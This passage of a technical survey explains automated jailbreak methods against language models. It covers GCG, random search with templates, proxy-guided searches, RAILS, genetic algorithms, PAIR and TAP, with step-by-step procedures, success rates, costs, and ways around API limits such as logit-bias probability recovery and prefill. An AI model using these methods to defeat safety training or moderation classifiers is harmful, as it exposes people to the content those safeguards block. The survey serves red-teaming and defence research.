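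The same procedure can also improve a model's answers. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out, without further training, what language models had already learned, so they searched for prompts that brought out the right answer. AutoPrompt takes one position in the prompt, uses the gradient to shortlist k tokens for it, runs the model with each one, and keeps the best. BERT classified the sentiment of 82.3% of film reviews correctly with a prompt found by AutoPrompt, compared with 63.2% with a prompt written by hand.

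ARCA, a 2023 method by Jones and colleagues, belongs to the same family. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) groups it with AutoPrompt as a coordinate-ascent method, which improves a string by changing one position at a time.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues adapted AutoPrompt to jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and called the result Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). In their experiments, the suffix has 20 tokens and the target string is the start of a reply that accepts and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". Repeating the request matters because a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless could also make "Sure" likely.

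Each step of GCG runs as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current suffix to get the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative estimates. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with one drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
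4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the exact loss of each.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The attack repeats this for 500 steps. In the published pseudocode, the winning copy replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. This may help the search leave a suffix that no single swap improves, but the last suffix isn't necessarily the best. For their attacks on several models, Zou and colleagues used the suffix with the lowest loss in the run.

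GCG and AutoPrompt use the same gradient estimate, but AutoPrompt picks one position before it tests any candidates, while GCG tests swaps at all positions and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and measured how often they could make a model output a given string word for word. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna 7B and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%. AutoPrompt probably wastes many steps on positions where no available swap helps much. Zou and colleagues suggest that a version of ARCA that considered all positions might do better still.

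Much of GCG is trial and error. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a 20-token suffix has about two million single-token swaps, and GCG uses the gradient to rule out more than 99.7% of them. It then samples from the shortlist without regard to rank, so the token with the best estimate at a position is no more likely to be sampled than the one ranked 256th. GCG runs the model on each of the 512 sampled swaps and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss, just as a gradient-free search would. In the toy example, "whisk" would make the shortlist, but "flour" would have a lower exact loss. GCG differs from a random search over single-token swaps only in its shortlist, and experiments are needed to measure how much the shortlist helps.

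A full attack uses 500 backward passes and 512 × 500 = 256,000 exact evaluations. Sitawarin and colleagues give the same total as an upper limit, since an attacker can stop early. They needed two to four hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, to attack a single request. They estimated that 256,000 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $18 at early 2024 prices, although that model's interface offers no gradients. This many evaluations is practical for a text model on the attacker's own hardware. If each one required a one-minute robot rollout, 256,000 would take about 178 days without a break.

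GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. It adds up the gradients and losses for all the requests, and otherwise proceeds as before. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

### Tokenizers

An attacker can add up the gradients of several models only if the models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GCG's gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and with a shared tokenizer each entry refers to the same token in every model. Zou and colleagues combined gradients this way for models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families. If the tokenizers differ, entry 5,000 might stand for "egg" in one model and "ing" in another, and the sum would be meaningless. An attacker who compares candidates only by their loss can give the same text to any number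 of models and add up the losses, even if their tokenizers differ.

The attacker can still send a finished suffix to a model with a different tokenizer, but only as text, and even the original model's tokenizer may not convert that text back into the tokens the search selected. For example, if the search places the tokens "pan" and "cake" side by side, they become "pancake" as text. If the vocabulary contains "pancake" as a single token, the tokenizer will probably use it instead. The model then receives a different sequence from the one the attacker tested, so the measured loss no longer applies.

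Wallace and colleagues met this problem with GPT-2, whose vocabulary contains parts of words. After every replacement, they converted the trigger to text and split it into tokens again. Changes to the tokens rarely affected their search, but their triggers were usually only three to six tokens long. A 20-token suffix has 19 places where neighbouring tokens might merge, plus the join with the request, so the problem is probably more common at that length. An attacker can avoid it by rejecting any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. A gradient-free search needs the same check if it edits tokens rather than text.

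The target string depends on the tokenizer too. Sitawarin and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B almost always begins its replies with a space token. The standard GCG code left this token out of the target, so the attack had to make the model skip a token it was very likely to produce. Adding the space, with no other change to the attack, raised the share of requests for which the model produced the exact target from 56% to 76%. Differences in published success rates can come from details like this as well as from the search method.

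### Correcting for distance

Several later attacks try to improve the shortlist. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* (Zhang, Jing and Wan, 2024) alternates between the usual gradient and one taken after putting a random token in the position. The second gradient is taken at a different point, so it can yield swaps that the first would not. In the paper's test, a search that kept five suffixes at a time made Llama 2 output 31.6% of a set of three-word strings. Adding the randomised gradient raised this to 36.0%.

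*TAO-Attack* takes a more direct approach to the problem with "whisk". Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, point out that the estimate g · (e_b − e_a) mixes two things: how well a swap follows the downhill direction, and how far it moves. A long jump in a mediocre direction can therefore outrank a short one in a good direction. TAO-Attack first ranks the candidates by direction alone, using the cosine of the angle between the swap and the downhill direction:

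cosine = −g · (e_b − e_a) / (|g| × |e_b − e_a|)

It keeps the k tokens with the highest cosine similarity at each position. It then samples from these, favouring tokens with larger estimated falls in the loss, and computes the exact losses as GCG does.

In the toy example, "flour" has a cosine of 0.89 and "whisk" 0.60, so a filter that kept only the best candidate would now choose correctly. If the filter kept both, "whisk" would again be the most likely to be drawn because its estimate is large. The cosine also does not protect against a jump that is in the right direction but too long. A token at (−4, −2) would lie exactly downhill from "egg", with a cosine of 1, but it would raise the loss from 5 to 20, so the exact check is still necessary.

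Xu and colleagues report that TAO-Attack succeeds more often and in fewer steps when it ranks token swaps by direction first. Their main comparison can't isolate this effect, because TAO-Attack also uses a new loss that penalises refusals and harmless answers after the target string. TAO-Attack had a 100% success rate on three open-weight models from 2023, compared with 54% to 98% for GCG, but I-GCG, an earlier variant without the direction filter, also reached 100%.

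### Optimising a blend of tokens

Another group of attacks chooses the tokens later. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model an average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Because the probabilities can change by small amounts, the attack can use ordinary gradient methods and change all 20 positions at once.

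At each step, the attack multiplies every probability by exp(−η × the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability), where η is a step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a position is half "egg" and half "flour", with derivatives of +2 and −2, and η is 0.1. The factors are about 0.82 and 1.22, and after rescaling the position is about 40% "egg" and 60% "flour". Further steps would keep shifting it towards "flour" as long as the derivative for "flour" stayed lower than the one for "egg".

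The attacker needs real tokens in the end, but a blend that works may stop working when each position is rounded to its most likely token. Earlier methods of this kind had trouble with rounding. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, neither GBDA nor PEZ, two of these methods, got either model to produce any of the exact strings. Biswas and colleagues add terms to the loss that push each position towards one token. They also round the suffix after every step, compute its exact loss, and keep the best rounded version so far.

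This method needs only about one gradient and one exact evaluation per step, compared with GCG's 512 evaluations, and the loss in Biswas and colleagues' tests levelled off within a few hundred steps. They report a higher success rate than GCG and two other attacks on five open-weight models, with every attack run for the same number of steps. Their proof that the method converges doesn't cover the version they tested, which adds Adam, a standard optimiser. The method also relies on the gradient much more than GCG does, since it has no random candidates to try when the gradient is misleading.

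### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, remove the backward pass from the attack. Before the attack, they record the model's internal state and the true gradient for many example suffixes, and fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the internal state. GCG then uses the predicted gradient to shortlist token swaps, but still computes exact losses to choose among them. The attacker needs white-box access to read the internal state and collect the training gradients, and has to fit a new formula for each use.

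On requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the predicted gradient worked about as well as the real one. The success rates were 50.9% and 49.4% on Qwen2.5 3B, 19.4% and 17.2% on Llama 2 7B, and 4.4% and 5.0% on the newer Qwen3 4B, with all differences within the margin of error. With predicted gradients, the attack processed 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second. However, the runs were short. GCG with real gradients handled about one request every five to ten seconds, while Sitawarin and colleagues needed hours. In a full-length attack with 512 evaluations per step, the backward pass is a small part of the work, so the speedup would probably be smaller.

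The similar success rates suggest that GCG can tolerate errors in its shortlist, because it uses exact losses to choose which swap to keep. Ciosek and colleagues also tried random suffixes without any search, which succeeded on 5.9% of the requests for Qwen2.5 and 8.1% for Llama 2. They did not try random candidates followed by GCG's exact check. That comparison would show whether the attack needed a gradient.

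## Searching for tokens with output probabilities alone

An attacker with score access can still compare candidates by their exact loss, as GCG does, but has no gradients to help choose which token swaps to test. The simplest alternative is to pick swaps at random.

### Random search over a suffix

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used random search against the main chat models of the time. They added a 25-token suffix to the request, replaced a few neighbouring tokens at a random position, and ran the model. They kept the change if it raised the log-probability of a chosen first token (usually "Sure"). Otherwise they undid it and tried another. Each run lasted up to 10,000 iterations, and they restarted the search up to ten times if it got stuck, although one run was usually enough.

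Suppose the cooking assistant that refuses pancake recipes receives the suffix "lamp river seven green", and "Sure" has a probability of 0.1%. Changing "river seven" to "bowl march" lowers the probability to 0.05%, so the attacker undoes the change. Changing "lamp river" to "menu quick" raises it to 0.4%, so the next change starts from "menu quick seven green". Each step takes one query and needs only one probability from the model, while GCG tests 512 candidates per step and needs the probability of every token in the target string.

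The search is much faster from a good starting point. Andriushchenko and colleagues first found a suffix for an easy request, then used it to start the search for harder requests to the same model. They call this self-transfer. Most requests then took fewer than 200 iterations. Fewer than one in ten took 4,000, which on Llama 3 8B meant about 21 minutes on one A100 processor.

### How much the template contributed

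Before starting the search, Andriushchenko and colleagues placed every request inside a hand-written template of instructions about the form of the reply, and they rewrote the template for models that resisted it. They report results for the template alone and for the template with a search, on 50 harmful requests with GPT-4 as the judge. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
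|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 100% | – |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, general template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, template with an example | 90% | 100% | – |

The template worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo without any search. On the two Llama models it never worked alone, so the search was essential there. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't report testing the search without the template, so we can't tell whether it would have worked alone. The template may have made "Sure" just likely enough for small changes in the suffix to have a visible effect.

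On two other models, the choice of template mattered more than the search. The general template never worked on GPT-4o, and adding random search barely helped, but a custom template succeeded 72% of the time before any search. Making that template also involved some search, because the team refined it by hand while watching the log-probabilities for one request. On R2D2, which its developers trained to resist GCG suffixes, a search with the general template succeeded only 12% of the time, while a template that contained an example answer succeeded 90% of the time without a search.

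The 100% success rates depend somewhat on the judge. For the strongest attack on Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 88% when Llama Guard 2 was the judge. GPT-4 also gave the top score to some Claude 2.1 replies that copied the template's outline without filling it in, although this rarely happened with other models.

An attacker can also make random search easier by ruling out most of the vocabulary beforehand. In a 2024 competition, entrants had to find secret trigger strings that the organisers had trained into five copies of Llama 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed most between the copies. This cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the copies and 480 for the fifth. They won with a random search over those tokens, helped by gradients on some of the copies. But comparing embeddings requires the weights, so an attacker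 with only score access has to narrow the search another way.

### Letting a local model pick the candidates

An attacker can run an open-weight model locally as a proxy for the target. Testing a suffix on the proxy uses none of the query budget, so the attacker can test thousands there and send only the most promising to the target.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) call their version Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ) in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. It keeps a pool of the 128 best suffixes found so far. In each round, it takes the best one, makes 8,192 copies with one random token swap in each, and computes their losses on the proxy. It then queries the target for the true losses of the 32 copies with the lowest proxy losses. A copy replaces the worst suffix in the pool if its true loss is lower. The attacker can stop scoring a copy as soon as its loss is too high to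 enter the pool, which reduced the cost by about 30%.

Hayase and colleagues used GCQ to try to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output each of 574 harmful strings word for word. It succeeded for 79.6% of the strings at a cost of up to 10 cents each, and for 86.0% at up to 20 cents. The proxy was Mistral 7B, which had no safety training. It evidently ranked candidates well enough for this attack, though a model that doesn't refuse is poorly suited to developing a complete jailbreak.

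As with the template, the starting point mattered a good deal. Hayase and colleagues began each search with the target string repeated as often as it would fit in 20 tokens, which alone was enough to make the model output 28% of the strings. When they began with random tokens, only two of the first 20 strings succeeded. Length also mattered, with a success rate of 97.9% for targets of up to 20 tokens. The 39 longer targets that had failed all succeeded with a 40-token suffix and a budget of $2 each.

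PAL, which Sitawarin and colleagues developed at about the same time, also uses the proxy's gradients. It starts with a suffix that already works on the proxy. At each step, it shortlists token swaps by gradient, as GCG does, and samples 128 candidates. It sends the 32 with the lowest proxy loss to the target, and the best of those becomes the new suffix. Between steps, the attacker can also train the proxy on the target's replies to make the two models more alike. RAL, a simpler version, has no proxy and sends 32 random candidates to the target at each step.

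Sitawarin and colleagues used Vicuna 7B as the proxy and allowed 25,000 queries for each of 50 requests. They decided which replies were harmful by reading them.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | 26% | – | – |
| PAL | 48% | 78% | 70% |
| PAL with proxy training | 42% | 84% | 74% |

The proxy nearly doubled the success rate on Llama 2 for the same number of queries. It also raised the average cost of a success to $1.54, compared with $0.60 for RAL, because the attacker must pay for computing time on the proxy. (RAL's average may also be low because it succeeded on fewer requests, probably the easier ones.) A proxy is therefore most useful when queries to the target are scarce or expensive. Training the proxy made no clear difference, since the gaps in the table are only two or three requests.

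The proxy seems more useful for rejecting bad candidates than for identifying the best one. Without training, the proxy's loss often stayed level or rose as the search lowered the target's loss. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the two losses rise and fall together across random suffixes but not among the few best. The choice of proxy also matters. In tests by Hayase and colleagues on Vicuna 7B, GCQ succeeded for 79.1% of the strings when the target was its own proxy and 38.8% when the proxy was the larger Vicuna 13B.

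Hayase and colleagues also built a version of GCQ without a proxy. It tries one random token at every position, then spends its remaining tries on the position where the loss fell most. Without access to the weights, they used a proxy-free attack on OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier that returns a score for each category of harmful text. The loss was the sum of these scores. After 2,000 requests to the service, which was free at the time, they had a single 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new strings past the classifier. About a third of the strings in the full set would have passed without the suffix, but it worked on nearly all of the rest.

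### A likely opening and a harmful answer

A model may begin with "Sure" and then refuse or change the subject, so a likely opening does not guarantee a harmful answer.

Andriushchenko and colleagues saw this when they varied the length of the suffix on Gemma 7B, with 1,000 iterations per run. Suffixes of 60 tokens had the lowest success rate, although they were not the worst at making "Sure" likely. With so much extra text in the prompt, the model often answered an unrelated question. Suffixes of about 25 tokens worked best.

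A suffix can also succeed without producing the target string. PAL jailbroke the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 37 requests, but only six of the replies repeated the target string exactly. Some of the others differed by a word or a contraction, and some skipped the polite opening and went straight to the content. The suffix with the lowest loss is therefore not necessarily the most useful, and an attacker who keeps only that suffix may discard others that would have worked.

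### RAILS

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, designed an attack around this gap. RAILS, short for Random Iterative Local Search, uses no gradients, proxy or template. The attacker needs the target's logits and, at the end, some complete replies. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Make 1,024 copies of the current suffix, each with a random token swap.
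2. Run the model on every copy and compute its loss.
3. Save every copy in a history, together with its loss and the number of the iteration.
4. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new current suffix, even if its loss is higher than before.

The attack repeats this for 400 to 600 iterations. Apart from the history, the procedure is close to GCG without the gradient shortlist. Nurlanov and colleagues also changed the loss.

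The ordinary loss scores each target token as if the model had already written all the earlier ones. A suffix can therefore get credit for making the third token likely even if the model would never have written the first. RAILS adds an auto-regressive loss that withholds this credit. For target token k, it is

- −log P(yₖ), the same as in the ordinary loss, if the model would itself have written all the earlier target tokens by choosing the most likely token each time;
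- a fixed penalty of 100 otherwise.

The search minimises 0.9 times the auto-regressive loss plus 0.1 times the ordinary loss. Suppose the target has three tokens, "Sure", "take" and "eggs", and the search compares three suffixes. Both losses below are averages over the three tokens.

| Suffix | Probabilities of the target tokens | What the model writes | Ordinary loss | Auto-regressive loss | Combined loss |
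|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.90, 0.90 | "Sorry" | 0.61 | 67.2 | 60.5 |
| B | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | "Sure here" | 1.34 | 33.9 | 30.6 |
| C | 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | "Sure take eggs" | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

With suffix A, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.7, so the model outputs it first. The first target token contributes −log 0.2, or 1.61, and the other two contribute 100 each, so the average is 67.2. With suffix B, the model outputs "Sure", but then "here" is more likely than "take". The first two tokens contribute 0.51 and 1.20, and only the third incurs the penalty. With suffix C, every target token is the most likely one at its position, so there is no penalty.

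The ordinary loss ranks A first, even though A leads to an apology, because the two values of 0.90 were calculated as if the model had already said "Sure". The combined loss ranks C first, B second and A last. In effect, raising a token's probability improves the combined loss little until the search has got the earlier tokens right.

PAL had already used a similar rule to save queries. Scoring one token of the target through OpenAI's interface could take two queries, so scoring 32 candidates against an 18-token target could take 1,152 queries per step, and a budget of 25,000 would last only 21 steps. PAL dropped a candidate as soon as the model's reply departed from the target, if another candidate had matched more of it.

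The new loss does not solve the problem of replies that agree and then refuse, since it still measures only the target string. RAILS deals with that problem by choosing from the history. A full run saves as many as 614,400 suffixes, far too many to generate a complete reply for each, so the attacker picks 100:

- the 50 with the lowest loss in the whole run;
- the best suffix from each of 50 randomly chosen iterations.

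The attacker then generates a full reply with each suffix, uses a classifier to find the harmful replies, and keeps up to 20 suffixes that worked. A separate classifier judges the final test. The random iterations add variety, because the suffixes with the lowest losses tend to be near-copies of each other and fail together. Choosing all 100 by loss succeeded about 78% of the time in this validation stage, compared with 86% for the mixed selection. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) takes a related approach with gradients, running several short GCG-style searches and choosing among their final suffixes.

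Nurlanov and colleagues removed parts of RAILS to see which mattered. On Llama 2 7B, with 250,000 evaluations and a 20-token suffix, the full attack had a success rate of 80%. The rate was 77% without the auto-regressive loss, and 78% with one final attempt instead of 20. Without any of the three additions, it was 42%, about equal to GCG's with the same budget. Most of the gain therefore came from selecting suffixes from the history, and very little from the new loss.

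The 78% for a single attempt is closer to a success rate for the best of 100 tries. In a direct attack, the model used for selection is also the target, so the attacker has already tried 100 suffixes on it and seen which ones work. The 42% comes from one suffix chosen only by its loss. A useful comparison would be 100 random suffixes with no search. Ciosek and colleagues found that random suffixes did much worse than searched ones, but they sampled only one per request.

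RAILS shows that a search can succeed without a template. On HarmBench requests, its best success rates were 90.2% on Llama 2, 92.7% on Llama 3, and 100% on Vicuna, Qwen and Baichuan 2. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, in which case each request would count for about 2.4 points. The random search with a template scored 82% on Llama 2 and 95% on Llama 3, in figures that Nurlanov and colleagues took from earlier work, so neither approach is clearly ahead. All five models are from 2023 or 2024, and the paper reports no RAILS results for newer ones.

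Without a template, the attack needs many more queries. RAILS found its first successful suffix after an average of 12 iterations (about 12,000 candidates) on Vicuna and 173 iterations (about 177,000 candidates) on Llama 2. RAL, which also has no template, succeeded on only 26% of requests to Llama 2 with 25,000 queries.

BEAST, from *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), is a quicker gradient-free method that uses beam search, with a language model proposing the tokens to try. The paper reports that it is 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks. It seems to give up a lot of effectiveness for that speed. In the results that Nurlanov and colleagues collected, BEAST succeeded on 92.6% of requests to Qwen but only 12.2% of those to Vicuna and none of those to Llama 2.

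### What commercial interfaces reveal

An attacker can run RAILS on any open-weight model, but whether a score-based attack works on a commercial model depends on what its provider returns. OpenAI's changes in 2023 and 2024 show how much this can matter.

Until about September 2023, OpenAI's interface could return log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt, so an attacker could add the target string to the prompt and score it directly. After OpenAI removed this feature, the interface still returned the five most likely tokens at each position of the reply, but "Sure" is rarely among them when a model is about to refuse.

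Both Hayase and colleagues and Sitawarin and colleagues got round the limit with logit bias, a setting that let users add a constant b to the logit of any token. A large enough bias pushes "Sure" into the top five. If the interface then reports a probability of q, the true probability is

p = q / (eᵇ(1 − q) + q)

For example, a bias of about 6.9 multiplies a token's odds by 1,000. If the reported probability is then 50%, the true probability is about 0.1%. In March 2024, OpenAI changed the interface so that the bias no longer affected the reported probabilities, and the trick stopped working. Hayase and colleagues note that a slower method still worked in May 2024. The attacker could search for the smallest bias that made the model choose a given token, but this took many more queries.

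Among other providers in January 2024, according to Sitawarin and colleagues, one of Cohere's interfaces returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, Google's PaLM 2 returned the top five, and Anthropic's interface and Google's Gemini returned none. That list is too old to show what these companies offer in 2026. As described earlier, Anthropic's interface gave an outside tester no log-probabilities in 2026, and OpenAI's Java library allows up to 20 per position, though not every model necessarily returns them.

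An interface that lists probabilities for only 20 tokens is enough for a search that measures only the first token of the response, as long as that token is on the list. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that an attacker can often get it onto the list by changing the wording of the prompt, so their template helped them see the token's probability as well as raise it. GCQ, PAL and RAILS are harder to run through such an interface because every token of the target string would have to be on the list. Nurlanov and colleagues attacked commercial models only with suffixes they had found on open-weight models.

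The scores can also be noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with settings that should have made the output repeatable, and got varying log-probabilities. Such variation can make a useless change appear to improve the score, so a random search keeps it. Noise was less of a problem for GCQ. In a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.068, while the best and worst suffixes in the pool usually differed by at least 3.

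Withholding scores prevents these searches from running directly on the target, but other features of an interface can make a search unnecessary. In 2024, Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of the model's reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues used this feature to insert the target string, together with their template, and report a 100% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without any search. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that providers could remove log-probabilities and logit bias, but note that this would make the interface less useful to legitimate customers and would not stop attacks that use only the text of the reply.

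## Searching when the model returns only text

A search needs a number that improves as the attacker gets closer to the goal. When the model returns only text, the attacker has to compute that number from the wording of the reply. The attacker can measure how similar the reply is to the desired one, or ask a second language model, the judge, to grade it.

### Evolving strings of tokens

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, used similarity to guide a genetic algorithm. They wanted a universal suffix, a single string that works on many requests, and they attacked Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, both from 2023. The search runs as follows:

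1. Create a population of 10, 20 or 30 suffixes, each made of 20, 40 or 60 random tokens.
2. Draw 50 harmful requests at random, append each suffix to all of them, and run the model. A separate text model turns every reply, and the reply the attacker wants, into vectors. A suffix's fitness is the average cosine similarity between the two.
3. Copy the fittest fifth of the population into the next generation unchanged.
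4. To choose a parent, pick two suffixes at random and take the fitter one.
5. Cut two parents at the same random point and swap their tails to make two children.
6. Replace randomly chosen tokens in the children with random tokens.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat for 100 generations. Suppose the parents are "lamp river seven green" and "menu quick bowl march", and both are cut in the middle. The children are "lamp river bowl march" and "menu quick seven green", and a mutation might change the second to "menu quick seven spoon". If "menu quick" makes the cooking assistant mention ingredients before it refuses, the reply is a little closer to a recipe, so suffixes with those two tokens tend to win their pairings and become more common.

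Averaging over 50 requests also makes the score more informative. A suffix that works on three of the 50 scores higher than one that works on none, even if the other 47 replies are identical refusals. Each generation requires 50 queries per suffix, for a total of 50,000 to 150,000 over the whole search, depending on the population size. GCG uses up to 256,000 evaluations for a single request.

On requests not used in the search, the suffixes succeeded about 95% of the time on Vicuna and 98% on Llama 2, compared with 0.6% and 16.3% without a suffix. These rates are probably much too high. Lapid and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it began with a fixed phrase of agreement and contained none of five refusal phrases. They had also told the model to open with that phrase if it knew the answer and with a set refusal otherwise, so the suffix only had to make the model switch from one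 supplied opening to the other. One reply in their table of successes answers a request about mass harm with advice on treating crop pests. Llama 2 was also easier to break than Vicuna in these results, the reverse of the pattern in most other attacks.

A successor, *GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the genetic algorithm but uses a stricter fitness function. A reply that contains a stock refusal phrase scores −1. Any other reply scores its similarity to the desired answer minus its similarity to a typical refusal, so a reply with similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.5. This stops the search from rewarding a refusal that happens to share words with the target, but it also gives a near miss that contains a refusal phrase the same score as a flat refusal. Besides random tokens, the attack can now start from common English words, which a language model works into sentences.

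With ten suffixes, 20 requests per suffix and 100 generations, the search takes about 20,000 queries. Anifer and colleagues then tested the suffixes on 520 requests and counted scores of at least 0.6 as successes. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a model from 2024, the success rate rose from 6.0% without a suffix to 12.0% with meaningless suffixes and 19.6% with readable ones. Their other target was the base version of Qwen2.5 3B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so an attack had little to overcome. It complied with 92.9% of requests without an attack, and the suffixes slightly lowered that rate.

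*AutoDAN* (2023) produces more readable text. Its genetic algorithm starts with human-written jailbreak prompts and recombines their sentences and words. It needs access to the model's scores, though, because its fitness function is the log-probability of a target string, as in GCG. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) therefore lists it as not black-box. AutoDAN's results vary widely with the target model. For one version of the attack, *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports success rates of 75% on Mistral 7B, 56% on Vicuna 7B and 9% on Llama 2 13B. *AutoDAN* itself reports poor results on Llama 2 when the developer's standing instructions are strict.

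### Letting a language model write the next attempt

Random mutation doesn't use the information in a refusal. If the assistant refuses to discuss pancakes but offers to talk about breakfast in general, a person would know what to try next, and a language model might too.

PAIR, from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, relies on this. It uses an attacker model, a target and a judge. The attacker's instructions state the goal and suggest one of three approaches: logical argument, an appeal to authority, or role-play. Each round has four steps:

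1. The attacker writes a prompt and a short assessment of how it improves on the last one.
2. The target answers the prompt without seeing the earlier attempts.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and grades the attempt. The grade can be a number from 1 to 10, but the 2024 version of the paper uses a simple yes or no.
4. If the attempt failed, the prompt, reply and grade go into the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again.

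Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per request, each with at most three attempts, for a maximum of 90 queries. They used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge. They tested 100 harmful requests on target models from 2023 and early 2024.

| Target | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
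| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

GCG succeeded on 56% of the requests to Vicuna and 2% of those to Llama 2. The averages in the table leave out failed requests, which use all 90 queries. With those included, PAIR needed about 120 queries per success on GPT-4 Turbo and 2,200 on Llama 2, still far fewer than GCG. It is less clear how much the feedback contributes. Each conversation allows only two revisions, so much of PAIR's success may come from making 30 separate starts.

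In TAP, introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the attacker writes several variations of each prompt instead of one. Before any reach the target, an evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the original request. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the replies, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as beam search with scores from 0 to 10, where 10 means success. Earlier attacks ran the same kind of search over single words, but TAP rewrites a whole prompt at each step.

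On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7. On GPT-4o, the rates were 94% and 78%, and TAP used 60% fewer queries. Mehrotra and colleagues checked the replies both with GPT-4 and by hand. When they removed branching, so that each prompt had only one variation, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When they removed pruning instead, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

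These counts cover only queries to the target. The attacker and evaluator models also have to run, but both can run locally, so saving queries matters most when the target is slow or expensive. Researchers have since adapted PAIR to robots, as RoboPAIR, and compared TAP with GCG on agents that use tools.

The attack now depends on how well the attacker model writes prompts and whether it complies. PAIR can try only what its attacker model writes, so it can miss strings that no one would think of but that a random search might find. This may explain PAIR's 4% success rate on Llama 2. RAILS reached 90% on the same model, but it had access to logits, used thousands of times more queries and was scored by a different judge. A safety-trained attacker model may also refuse to help, so Basani and Zhang used an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B to write their initial suffixes.

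### Paying for the search once

PAIR and TAP start a new search for every request. GASP and SALSA instead train a model to generate suffixes, so most of the computation happens before the attack.

GASP starts with about 11,800 suffixes that the uncensored model wrote for 519 harmful requests. A second model, the generator, learns to produce similar ones. Basani and Zhang then adapt the generator to a particular target. For each training request, the generator writes a batch of suffixes, and GASP represents each as a vector. It tests two suffixes on the target and has a judge score the replies, with lower scores for more harmful replies. Assuming that suffixes with similar vectors will get similar scores, GASP then predicts the score of every untested suffix and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

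The attack uses the predictions to choose which suffix to test next. One rule that Basani and Zhang tried picks the suffix with the lowest value of

μ − βσ

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose suffix A has a predicted score of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, suffix B has 1.2 with 0.5, and β is 1. The values are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, so GASP tests B, which looks worse on average but might turn out much better. The search has a budget of only six tests per request. Further training then makes the generator favour the suffixes that scored best.

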